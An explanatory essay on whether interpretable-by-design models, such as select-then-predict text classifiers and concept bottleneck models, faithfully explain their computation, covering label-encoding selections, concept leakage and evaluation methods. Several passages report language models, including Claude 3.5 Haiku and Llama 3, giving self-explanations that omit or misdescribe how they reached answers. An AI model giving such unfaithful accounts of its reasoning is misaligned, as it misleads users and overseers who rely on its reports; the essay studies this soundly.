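# Can an interpretable bottleneck be trusted to explain a model? Evidence from models that trade capability for readability

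## What the explanation is supposed to explain

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning that studies how a trained model gets from its input to its output. These models are mostly neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers set automatically during training. A person can inspect all of these numbers and still not know why the network turned down a loan application. Some researchers study the finished network as it is. Others train a different network, whose computation has to pass through something people can read, such as a list of named concepts or a small number of connections. The readable network is usually less accurate, and the explanation it provides applies to that network, which may not work like the networks everyone else uses.

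A neural network converts text or an image into a list of numbers and processes it in layers of units called neurons. Each neuron in the first layer multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, often one that turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the neuron's activation. With this function, a neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the inputs 3 and 4 has activation 6 − 4 = 2. If the inputs are 1 and 4, the sum is −2 and the activation is 0. One layer's activations are the next layer's inputs, and the last layer's numbers are the prediction, for instance a probability for "yes" or a probability for every possible next word. During training, a program compares predictions with correct answers and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error (the "loss").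 After training, the weights are fixed, while the activations change with every input.

Language models mostly use a design called the transformer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, write out its arithmetic. At each word position the network keeps a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and every layer adds to it:

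new stream = old stream + attention output + perceptron output

The attention part moves information between word positions, and the perceptron part (a small network of the kind just described) transforms the information at each position. Because the parts' outputs are added together, a researcher can ask how much each part contributed.

### Features, superposition, circuits and ablation

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the text being in French. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes the network harder to interpret than if each feature had its own neuron. The usual explanation for these mixed responses is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons.

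A toy example shows how that can work. Suppose two neurons, whose activations can be negative in this example, have to store three features: French text, legal text and recipes. French text produces the activations (1, 0), legal text (−0.5, 0.87) and recipes (−0.5, −0.87), which are three directions 120 degrees apart. To test for French, a later layer multiplies the two activations by 1 and 0, adds the products, and sets any negative result to zero. French text scores 1, while legal text and recipes score −0.5, which becomes 0. Two neurons can therefore store three features, provided the features rarely occur together. A French contract would score only 0.5 for French and 0.5 for law. The first neuron's activation also changes in response to all three features. According to Barez and Wu's survey, superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, because neurons can also mix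 unrelated features in networks that have room to spare.

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. In the textbook example, a language model given the sequence A B C A B tends to continue the repetition by predicting C. Researchers traced this behaviour in a small two-layer transformer to two attention components working in sequence. The first copies information about each word to the next position, so the position holding C also holds information about the B before it. The second uses the latest B to find that position and raises the probability of the word there, C.

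The standard way to check such an explanation is ablation, which means setting a component's value to zero, or to its average over many inputs, and seeing what changes. If the behaviour fades, the component was necessary for it. To test whether a circuit is sufficient, researchers keep the circuit and overwrite everything outside it. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the behaviour. Ablation can also mislead researchers about a component's label. In the toy case, zeroing the first neuron deletes French entirely and cuts the scores for law and recipes from 1 to 0.75, so a researcher who had named it "the French neuron" would find partial support for the name.

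### Explaining a model and constraining one

An ordinary model is a network trained only to perform its task. A post-hoc explanation is an account of that model produced after training, by a method the model was not trained to support. The explanation may be a heat map over the input words, or a simpler model that imitates the original.

A constrained model has readability imposed on it from the start, or by later alteration. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, put the idea as an optimisation problem. Among all the models of a certain kind, find the one that minimises

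average loss + C × interpretability penalty,

subject to any hard limits on the model's form. The penalty might count the rules in a list. The constant C sets the exchange rate: if one fewer rule is worth 0.01, training will accept an extra percentage point of error to drop a rule. The point or property that is meant to force the computation into readable form is the interpretable bottleneck.

*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability as built in if the readable parts lie on the path from input to output, so that changing one of them directly changes the output. This is a sensible minimum requirement, but a variable can meet it while most of the computation happens elsewhere. The paper also includes hybrid designs with a side channel, through which information can bypass the readable part, and describes them as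 giving up some of the match between explanation and computation in exchange for capability.

### Convincing explanations and true ones

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, which earlier work had often conflated. An explanation is plausible if it convinces its readers, and faithful if it accurately describes the computation that produced the output. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a broad survey, still evaluates explanations by these two criteria.

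A model's explanation can be convincing without fully describing its computation, even for primary-school arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts what researchers found inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, as it computed 36 + 59. The network used features that calculate and also something like a lookup table, with a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had reached the answer, its reply described adding digit by digit and carrying the one. Most readers would accept that reply, although it leaves out part of the computation. The same paper examined 1,000 recent papers on chain-of-thought, the step-by-step text that a language model produces before its answer. It classed 217 of them as basing a method or a safety argument on the assumption that this text is a true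 record of the computation.

Asking people whether an explanation looks right will not catch this, because it measures plausibility. Checking whether explanations help people make better decisions will not catch it either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when a model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlights looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

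Jacovi and Goldberg hold readable designs to the same standard: "Inherent interpretability is a claim until proven otherwise." Their example is attention, whose weights are part of the network's computation and measure how much one word position draws on another. For a while researchers took these weights as a built-in explanation, but later experiments cast doubt on that. Because any explanation simpler than the model loses something, Jacovi and Goldberg ask for degrees of faithfulness on stated tasks and kinds of input, rather than requiring perfect faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls measuring faithfulness an open problem because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results vary across tasks and models. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes formal conditions to aim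 for in training.

### Three questions that need separate answers

Suppose a hospital has an ordinary network that detects pneumonia from chest X-rays, and a research team trains a constrained network that must first score a few named concepts, such as "fluid in the lung", and then decide from those scores alone. The constrained network flags a patient and reports a high score for fluid. Did that score actually drive the decision? Does its label describe it correctly, or does the score also carry other information about the image (researchers call this leakage)? And can we learn anything from it about the ordinary network, which has no such variable? Answering "yes" to one question leaves the other two open. The decision may depend entirely on a score whose name is wrong, and a correctly named score that drives the constrained network may have no counterpart in the ordinary one.

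It is tempting to settle the matter of the ordinary network by comparing performance. If both networks are right 90 per cent of the time, surely they have learned much the same thing? The arithmetic says otherwise. On a yes/no task, two models disagree exactly when one of them is wrong and the other right, so

share of disagreements = first error rate + second error rate − 2 × share of cases where both are wrong.

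Each network makes 100 mistakes on the same 1,000 X-rays, so the two are equally accurate, but how often they disagree depends on how much their mistakes overlap. If they share no mistakes, they disagree on 200 X-rays, a fifth of the total. If their mistakes are independent, both are wrong on an average of 10 X-rays and they disagree on an average of 180. They always agree only if they are wrong on exactly the same X-rays.

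Agreement on individual cases is better evidence, but it does not show that two models compute their answers in the same way. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives the example of COMPAS, a proprietary score that American judges use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple linear model to the scores, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too, even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, and that COMPAS appears not to be linear. A model fitted to the scores can therefore use race even if the original does not. It remained unclear whether COMPAS depends on race in some other way.

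The difference between two such models may not show until conditions change. Rudin also mentions a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable", which was printed on X-ray images to mark the type of machine. In a hospital that mostly uses portable machines for its sickest patients, a network relying on that word could agree very often with one relying on how the lungs look. The two would agree less often if the hospital changed its equipment.

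### The case for models that need no explaining

Rudin concludes that, for serious decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes (models too complicated or too secret for anyone to follow) and use interpretable models instead. She argues that an explanation that matched the original model perfectly would be a readable version of it, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation is wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the reader cannot tell which. Many explanations also contain too little information to help. She shows two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog, one giving the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same.

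Her alternative to COMPAS predicts an arrest within two years if the person is male and aged 18 to 20, or is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences; otherwise it predicts none. An algorithm found these rules in data from Broward County, Florida, where they had similar error rates to COMPAS. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each person. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

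Rudin explains why a readable model that performs so well should exist by appealing to the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's name for the fact that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. If the set of good models is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) proves that the set contains simpler models under certain assumptions. Roughly, if the set is big enough to contain a whole neighbourhood of complicated functions, and a simpler family of functions comes close to every function in that neighbourhood, then some of the simpler functions must also be in the set.

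The later *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) attributes the effect to noise, which is present when the inputs do not fully determine the outcome. Noise makes measured error vary more from sample to sample, and complicated models then fit accidents of the training data and do worse on new cases. Analysts respond by restricting the search to simpler models, and a larger share of that smaller family performs about equally well. Simple models have often matched complex ones in practice. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) recalls trying to predict manhole fires in New York from messy records, where no complex method beat plain logistic regression. She also quotes a credit-scoring expert whose simple scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connections.

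*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* gives an exception to the argument, which is when labels follow from a complicated function without any noise. Rudin counts image recognition and language processing among these noiseless problems, and says that enormously complex networks dominate both. That explanation may need adjusting for language, because the earlier words in a text plainly don't determine the next one. There is noise, yet no short list of rules performs nearly as well as a modern language model. Presumably the argument fails here because it also requires that a simpler family of models can approximate the complicated one, and that condition isn't met.

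A further difficulty is that models with different internals can perform equally well, which is known as the Rashomon effect. Breiman used it to warn that two statisticians could fit the same data and reach contradictory conclusions about the underlying mechanism. This isn't a problem for Rudin, who would use the readable model and discard the other. But a researcher who studies a constrained model as a stand-in for an ordinary one has reason to doubt that the two have much in common.

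### What a constraint may cost

Breiman thought that accuracy and simplicity were generally in conflict. Rudin replies that he was considering only very simple models, linear ones and the decision trees that computers of the time could find. Rudin and colleagues say there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, but they mean across the whole process of data analysis, in which a readable model helps people find errors in the data. They grant that sparsity, the use of few variables or rules, almost always reduces accuracy somewhat. For images, sound and text, they also change what "interpretable" means. One of their preferred image classifiers shows which parts of a picture resemble stored examples, such as the head of a particular species of sparrow. The classifier does use this comparison in its computation, but the layers that turn pixels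 into something comparable are still an ordinary network.

The loss of capability is harder to dismiss for language models. Gao and colleagues write that models designed to be transparent have historically lacked the power for complex language tasks. They think recent work shows that a model can be both readable and capable, though most of the designs they review had been tested only at small or moderate scale. A model restricted to a list of concepts loses any information that the task needs but the list omits. Barez and colleagues report that removing most of a network's connections also lowers its performance, although making the network larger recovers some of it.

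A loss of capability matters for explanation as well as for usefulness. Wherever the ordinary model succeeds and the constrained one fails, the ordinary model must be computing something the constrained one is not, so an explanation of the constrained model can't cover it. Even where both succeed, the constraint may have changed the method the model learned. Suppose the constraint limits connections, and lookup tables need more of them than carrying does. The constrained model might then add 36 and 59 by carrying the one, as taught in school. A faithful explanation of that model, applied to the ordinary one, would repeat the mistake in Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of itself.

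The 2026 surveys are more cautious than the phrase "interpretable by design" suggests. Barez and colleagues treat interpretability as a spectrum and say that current designs make networks easier to analyse but not immediately understandable. They also warn that a feature with a clear meaning may have no causal effect on what the network does next. Gao and colleagues find that researchers mostly judge built-in interpretability by proxies such as sparsity, which do not guarantee that the parts mean anything to a person. They also find that, without proper verification, a built-in explanation can be plausible but unfaithful. They suggest testing these models with post-hoc methods, which built-in interpretability was supposed to make unnecessary.

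## Text classifiers that may read only the words they select

One way to build a readable bottleneck into a text classifier is to hide most of the text from the part that makes the prediction. *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) tried this on beer reviews, using two networks. The first, the selector, reads the whole review and picks out a few words. The second, the predictor, receives only those words and estimates how many stars the reviewer gave for, say, the beer's appearance. If it predicts five stars from the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color", that phrase serves as the explanation for the prediction. Such designs are called select-then-predict models.

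### How the selector learns

Nobody tells the selector which words matter. The training data contain only reviews and ratings, with the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. For each word the selector outputs a probability of picking it. The training program draws a selection using these probabilities, passes it to the predictor and computes a cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × words selected + λ₂ × switches

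A switch is a point where a selected word stands next to an unselected one, so the last term penalises scattered words and favours phrases. The researchers choose the constants λ₁ and λ₂, and one of their settings was 0.0003 and 0.0006. An error of 0.1 in the predicted rating adds 0.01 to the loss. In a ten-word review, selecting the third, fourth and fifth words adds 3 × 0.0003 for the words and 2 × 0.0006 for the switches, or 0.0021 in total. Selecting the second, fifth and eighth adds 0.0045, because there are six switches. Training makes selections with a lower loss more likely while adjusting the predictor to do better with the words it receives.

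Lei and colleagues checked the selections on about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. When the model predicted the rating for appearance, 96.3 per cent of the words it selected came from sentences about appearance. The figures were 95.1 per cent for smell and 80.2 per cent for palate, and the selections covered 7 to 14 per cent of the text. For a network that picked words by attention weight, the figures were 80.6, 88.4 and 65.3 per cent, in the same order. The model's prediction error was close to that of a network that read the full text. The researchers had made the task easier, though, by choosing reviews whose aspect ratings were less correlated than usual.

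The design guarantees faithfulness only for the predictor, which cannot use a word that it never receives. A heat map over the input words doesn't guarantee even that. The selector still reads the whole text, so a word that it leaves out can affect the answer by changing which other words it picks.

### A comma for yes, a full stop for no

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) points out that the selector and predictor can learn a code, and gives punctuation as an example. Suppose the selector picks a comma when a review is positive and a full stop when it is negative. Nearly every review contains both marks, so the presence of a comma is not evidence of the reviewer's opinion. If half of 1,000 reviews are positive and the selector identifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly, it picks a comma in 475 positive reviews and 25 negative ones. A predictor that answers "positive" to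 every comma and "negative" to every full stop will then be right 95 per cent of the time, but the model's explanation for every decision will be a punctuation mark.

The predictor used only the comma, but the selector made the decision, and the comma doesn't show how. Training even favours the comma over the six-word phrase about the ruby colour if both lead to the same prediction, because with the constants above, the penalty is 0.0015 for a lone comma in mid-sentence and 0.0030 for the phrase.

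Such a code can develop by accident. If commas appear slightly more often in the selections from positive reviews, the predictor learns to treat a comma as a weak sign of a positive review. Selecting commas in positive reviews then lowers the training loss, so the selector does it more often, and the sign becomes stronger. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) describe this feedback in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*. They show an example in which a real model correctly classified a review as positive about a beer's appearance, with "." as the selected text. They acknowledge that they cherry-picked this example.

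They also trained a predictor on a randomly chosen tenth of each review. It reached about 95 per cent accuracy on its training reviews, whereas a predictor trained on full texts reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments. The first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised chance patterns in the training set. The selections were random, so they contained no code for it to learn. But the experiment shows how readily a predictor will use meaningless patterns, and a selector trained alongside it can turn such a pattern into a rule that also holds for new reviews.

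Selected words can be a code for a decision made from the whole text and still look like a sensible explanation. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical model in which an ordinary classifier first reads the whole text and decides whether it is positive. A selector then picks the three most positive words if the decision was "positive" and the three most negative words if it was not, and a predictor repeats the decision from those words. A reader who sees "charming", "fresh" and "funny" has no reason to be suspicious, yet the model is as opaque as the classifier inside it.

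### Classifying a digit from one pixel

*Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) measured this failure in L2X, an existing method that trains a selector and a predictor together, using pictures of handwritten digits. Each picture has 784 pixels, and the selector could show the predictor just one. The model still classified 96.0 per cent of the test pictures correctly, against 97.8 per cent for a network that saw all the pixels. A single pixel's value reveals very little about the digit, but the selector can signal the digit by which pixel it chooses, since there are 784 positions and only ten digits.

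The paper also proves that this is optimal under the training objective. The best solution selects at most one input per case if the inputs fully determine the label, there are at least as many inputs as classes, and the penalty grows with the number of inputs selected.

Training a new predictor on the selected pixels would not expose the problem, because it would learn the code too. Jethani and colleagues therefore built an evaluator, EVAL-X, that is trained without the selector's choices. It learns to classify pictures in which each pixel has a 50 per cent chance of being hidden. The hiding doesn't depend on the digit, so EVAL-X isn't trained to infer the digit from which pixels are visible. Given the single pixels that L2X had selected, it was right 11.4 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing among ten digits.

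This evaluator is a trained network, and its training images usually had half their pixels visible, so almost none showed only one. In a separate check, the researchers found that its scores were similar to those of models each trained on one particular subset of inputs. Even if 11.4 per cent is a little too low, that would not explain a fall from 96 per cent.

Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on randomly masked inputs. The predictor does not adapt to the selector's choices, so the selector has to find inputs that the predictor can already use. REAL-X was 93.8 per cent accurate on the digits, and the evaluator was still 86.7 per cent accurate when given REAL-X's selections.

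L2X was 75.0 per cent accurate at telling enlarged hearts from normal ones on chest X-rays, but the evaluator was only 54.0 per cent accurate when given the regions L2X had selected, which is little better than chance. Two radiologists compared the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays and gave REAL-X an average rank of 1.08, with the next best at 2.29. Their ranking is evidence that REAL-X's selections are plausible, but the evaluator's scores are a better test of faithfulness.

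### When the deciding input goes missing

A selection can mislead even when it contains no odd-looking code. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting whether a patient with chest pain will die. A blood test for troponin, a protein released by injured heart muscle, indicates whether to look at a heart scan or a chest X-ray. A selector can use the troponin result to choose the right image but leave the result out of the selection, so the explanation doesn't show why that image was relevant. In three artificial datasets built this way, the jointly trained methods selected the deciding input in only 24 to 62 per cent of cases, while REAL-X always selected it.

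Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, give a definition that covers the comma and the missing blood test alike. A selection encodes the answer if, for some selections that actually occur,

P(label | these words, and the selector chose them) ≠ P(label | these words).

In the punctuation example, the probability that a review is positive is 0.95 given that the selector chose the comma, but 0.5 given only that the text contains one. If these two probabilities are equal for every selection, the selection carries no information about the label beyond the words themselves, and the reader can take the words at face value.

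By this definition REAL-X can fail too. Puli and colleagues made pictures from four patches, two showing animals and two showing colours, in which one colour determined which animal counted towards the label. The label depends on both that colour and the animal that counts, so an honest and complete explanation needs both patches. When limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the animal that counted and left out the colour in every picture. An honest selection was still possible under that limit, but it could not also be complete.

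The random-mask evaluator did not flag this either. It scored such selections at −0.41 and an honest but less useful selection, which always showed the same patch, at −0.61. The score is the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct label, so higher is better, and guessing between two equally likely labels scores −0.69. The researchers' measure, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for whatever the choice itself reveals. It lowered the first score to −0.87 and left the second at −0.61. Another trained model has to estimate the penalty, and a bad estimate could give an honest selection a bad score.

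### Training against an opponent

Several groups still train the selector and predictor together, but add a network to discourage the selector from signaling the label in code. In *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, a third network tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out, and training penalizes the selector if that network succeeds. A selector that signals the label by choosing only a comma is therefore penalized, because it leaves out all the words that indicate the label. Zheng and colleagues object that the selector could choose all of those words and add its signal to them. The predictor might still use only the signal, and the longer selection would make the explanation look better.

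In 2025, Liu and colleagues proposed a remedy that searches for the code directly. A second selector, the attacker, searches each review for words that will make the predictor give the wrong answer. For example, if the predictor treats a full stop as proof of a positive review, the attacker can select a full stop from a negative one. Training then pushes the predictor towards giving both labels equal probability when it reads the attacker's selection. On beer reviews, attacks on the standard model succeeded very often. After this training, they succeeded about half the time, as they would if the predictor answered at random.

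The selections also became more similar to those of human annotators. On hotel reviews about service, the overlap score rose from 33.5 to 47.1 out of 100. The standard model had been 97.5 per cent accurate on that task, so its accuracy did not reveal that it mostly selected words people would not have chosen. However, overlap with human choices measures plausibility, and the attack results are better evidence about the code. Those results are also imperfect evidence, because an attacker can find genuine support for either label in a review that mixes praise and complaint.

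*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) turns a similar idea into a mathematical guarantee. A predictor called Arthur receives part of an image from either a helpful selector, Merlin, or a hostile one, Morgana, and does not know which. Suppose Merlin sends a piece of sea for every picture of a boat and a piece of sky for every picture of an island. Morgana can send Arthur sky from a boat picture to make him answer "island". Arthur is allowed to answer "don't know", but he can resist this trick only if he stops treating sky as a sign of an island. If Arthur does well with Merlin and Morgana rarely succeeds, the features Merlin sends must be informative about the class. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025), which builds on this framework, notes that the original guarantees concern two classes, that the ideal version assumes Arthur and Morgana play optimally, and that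 the bounds depend on how often Morgana finds a convincing feature compared with Merlin. Trained networks may not meet these conditions.

### Training the two parts separately

A simpler approach is to keep the selector from learning from the predictor. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) start with an ordinary classifier that reads the full text. They score each word using its attention weights or its gradients, which measure how much the output would change if the word's representation changed slightly. A fixed rule keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring passage. They then train a new predictor on those extracts alone.

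The paper also measured the loss in capability on five tasks. The table gives F1 scores for the best version of each design. F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and its maximum is 1.

| Task | Text kept | Full text | Joint training (Lei and colleagues) | Separate training (Jain and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of single sentences | 20% | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News topics | 20% | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
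| Findings of medical trials | 10% | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Sentiment of long film reviews | 30% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Reading comprehension | 20% | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

With separate training the loss was between 0.01 and 0.09. It was largest on single sentences, where keeping a fifth of the text leaves three or four words. It was small on long reviews, perhaps because they repeat their verdict. People guessed the sentiment of a film review correctly 84 per cent of the time from a passage chosen at random, and 92 per cent of the time from one chosen by the model. A predictor can therefore do well on long reviews even if the selector has not found especially informative text.

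Separate training removes the feedback that builds up a code, since the selector is not rewarded when the predictor can decode its selections. Information about the answer can still get through. The scores come from a classifier that has already classified the text, and the new predictor trains on extracts chosen with those scores, so it can learn any regularity in how they were chosen. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, tested for this by giving another network only the pattern of selected and unselected positions, with none of the words, and having it predict the model's decision. For news topics, where guessing gives 25 per cent, it was right 41.4 per cent of the time for the jointly trained design and 35.4 per cent for the separately trained one. On a set of film reviews, where guessing gives 50 per cent, the figures were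 69.1 and 54.2. The pattern also reveals how long the text is, which may account for some of this. As Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge, the test shows that a signal is available to the predictor, but not whether the predictor uses it.

Separate training also does not explain the selector. Jain and colleagues say that their method does not readily show why a particular extract was chosen or how the predictor uses it. The extract does not explain the ordinary classifier that supplied the scores either, because that classifier read the whole text and may have decided on other grounds. The guarantee applies only to the new predictor.

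### What readers take a selection to mean

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nothing in the design ensures that the model selects its evidence before it reaches a verdict, though people who see highlighted words tend to assume that it does. They invent a review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and has also learned from human examples to highlight words that people would accept as reasons. It settles on "negative" because of "Iran" but passes "disappointed" to the classifier. The reader would think the model had simply misread "disappointed", although replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would have changed the verdict.

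Experiments by Zheng and colleagues suggest that people cannot work out what a selector is doing by watching it. They trained two select-then-predict models on film reviews and replaced single words with near-synonyms, such as "story" with "narrative". Among replacements that left the prediction unchanged, 33.5 per cent changed the selection in one model and 22.6 per cent in the other. In the less stable model, more than 70 per cent of the changes affected words other than the one replaced. Graduate students who knew machine learning studied ten examples and then tried to match selections to the original and altered sentences. They got 45 of 80 right, where guessing would give 40. This shows that a code could easily escape notice, though not that the models used one.

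Jacovi and Goldberg propose reversing the order. The predictor reads the full text and decides, and a selector then looks for words that lead the same predictor to the same decision. Because the decision comes first, the model loses no accuracy and the selector cannot use its choice of words as a code for the answer. Readers can now conclude only that the highlighted words support the decision, since other words may have mattered more. This is a post-hoc explanation of an ordinary model, but anyone can check that the highlighted words lead the model to the same decision.

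### Language models that quote their evidence

Researchers still build models that must select their evidence. *Tree-of-Evidence* (2026) applies this approach to inputs that combine several kinds of data, and reports that its selections preserve the full model's behaviour better than those of rival methods, including language models with up to 70 billion parameters. But people now more often ask a language model for an answer and the passages it relied on. The model can still use text it doesn't quote, so this method lacks even the limited guarantee of the 2016 design.

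*SAE-Audit* (2026) tested whether quoted evidence affected language models' predictions about 250 clinical trial plans. The models estimated the probability that each trial would be completed and quoted up to five pieces of evidence. The researchers then deleted the quoted passages and asked again. One model, deepseek-v4-flash, returned exactly the same probability in 37 per cent of cases. Some of these plans may have stated the same facts elsewhere, and small changes would not show if the model tends to give round numbers. Even so, a reader could not assume that the quoted evidence had affected the model's answer.

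Some evidence also supports language models' explanations of their own answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), five models predicted how another model would answer altered versions of a question, with and without that model's explanation of its original answer. The explanations improved the predictions by about 5 percentage points for the strongest predictors and 11 to 12 for smaller open-source ones. They therefore contain some information about the model's behaviour, but may still leave out an input that matters.

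Puli and colleagues found such an omission in Llama 3, a language model from Meta. They gave it short artificial reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow. That is it." In other versions, the closing words told the reader to swap the two adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for every word its choice had depended on. In more than 70 per cent of cases, Llama 3 named the correct adjective but left out the closing words, which determined whether the adjectives should be swapped. Someone who saw only "hollow" would wrongly expect the same verdict if the closing words changed.

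## Classifiers that must decide through named concepts

A selection of words can become a code because so many selections are possible. A concept bottleneck model has less freedom because it must make its prediction from its scores for a fixed list of concepts, like the imagined pneumonia detector that scores "fluid in the lung". *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) applied this older idea to modern networks. One of the paper's models grades arthritis in knee X-rays through ten concepts, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identifies bird species in photographs through 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape. A radiologist could lower the bone-spur score by hand and see whether the model still predicts severe arthritis.

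### How the two parts learn

The concept predictor turns the image into scores, and the label predictor turns the scores into an answer. Koh and colleagues get this structure from an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to have one neuron per concept. The training data must include the correct value of every concept as well as the correct answer. A concept loss measures how far each score is from its correct value, and a task loss does the same for the answer.

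The researchers compared three ways of training. In independent training, the label predictor learns from the true concept values and receives predicted scores only once the model is in use. In sequential training, the concept predictor learns first, and the label predictor then learns from its scores. In joint training, both parts learn at once, and the training program minimises

task loss + λ × sum of the concept losses.

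The constant λ controls how far the scores can drift from the concepts they are named after. Suppose a change to the scores lowers the task loss by 0.02 but raises the summed concept losses by 1. The total loss rises by 0.98 if λ = 1, so training discourages the change, but falls by 0.01 if λ = 0.01, so training favors it. Koh and colleagues used 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds.

The datasets contained 36,369 X-rays and 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The X-ray error below is the root mean square error on a scale from 0 to 3.

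| Model | X-ray grading error | Birds misidentified |
|---|---|---|
| Independent training | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential training | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint training | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary model | 0.441 | 17.5% |

On the X-rays, the constraint did not reduce performance, and the sequential model needed only about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary one. Radiologists use the same ten concepts when they assign the grade, so the list suits the task unusually well. On the birds, the constraint lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than 6 with the other two methods. Joint training is the only one of the three that can change the concepts to suit the answer.

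Such a model and an ordinary one can learn different things from the same pictures, which bears on whether the first can stand in for the second. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in one kind of place during training and in another during testing. The ordinary model misidentified 62.7 per cent of the birds and the joint model 48.2 per cent. Several species share each concept, so the concept predictor saw each concept against many backgrounds and was less likely to rely on the background.

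The researchers also looked for the concepts inside the ordinary bird model by training a simple linear classifier on its activations. The classifier got 9 per cent of concept values wrong, compared with 3 per cent for the bottleneck models. The ordinary model may store some concepts in a form that a linear classifier can't find, and even a classifier that made no errors would not have shown that the model used the concepts.

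### Correcting a concept by hand

When a bottleneck model gets a concept wrong, a person can overwrite the score with the true value and rerun the label predictor. On the X-rays, correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. The true values came from the dataset's annotations, so the experiment simulated an expert making corrections.

Correcting a concept score also tests the model. If the label predictor uses "bone spur" in its usual sense, substituting the true value should improve its answer on average. Koh and colleagues trained a joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, which let the scores drift, and the true values made its predictions slightly worse. When they replaced all ten concepts, independent training gave the best results, as expected, since its label predictor had learned from true values.

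The bird model's concept scores could be any number, so to correct one, the researchers had to choose a high value to stand for "yes" or a low value to stand for "no". A version whose label predictor received probabilities between 0 and 1 responded better to corrections, but its error was 22.4 per cent, compared with 19.9 per cent for the original.

A successful correction shows that the label predictor responds sensibly to the true value, but the original score may still have contained other information.

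### What a score can carry besides its name

Suppose a model gives one species of bird a score of 0.91 for "has wings" and another species 0.90. A person would read both as "yes", and a check of concept accuracy would mark both correct. But the label predictor can compute

100 × (score − 0.905),

which is +0.5 for the first species and −0.5 for the second. It can now tell them apart by a concept that they share. This is leakage. If we round both scores to 1, the formula gives 9.5 for each and the signal is gone.

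Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found a large amount of leakage in the X-ray model by training it with a single concept at a time. When they predicted the grade from the concept's true value, the error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept, while the jointly trained models had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. For one concept, the error was 0.80 with the true value and 0.44 with the joint model's score, which is about as good as the ordinary model with no constraint. The score must have carried a good deal of information about the grade itself. Independent training gave an error of 0.79 for the same concept, so it had added almost no such information.

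Leakage can occur even when training does not reward it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) had a model decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even using only two concepts, each standing for one particular digit. They removed both digits from the data, so the right value for both concepts was always "no" and gave no information about whether the digit was odd or even. The model was still right about 69 per cent of the time, even though sequential training gave the concept predictor no incentive to help with the answer.

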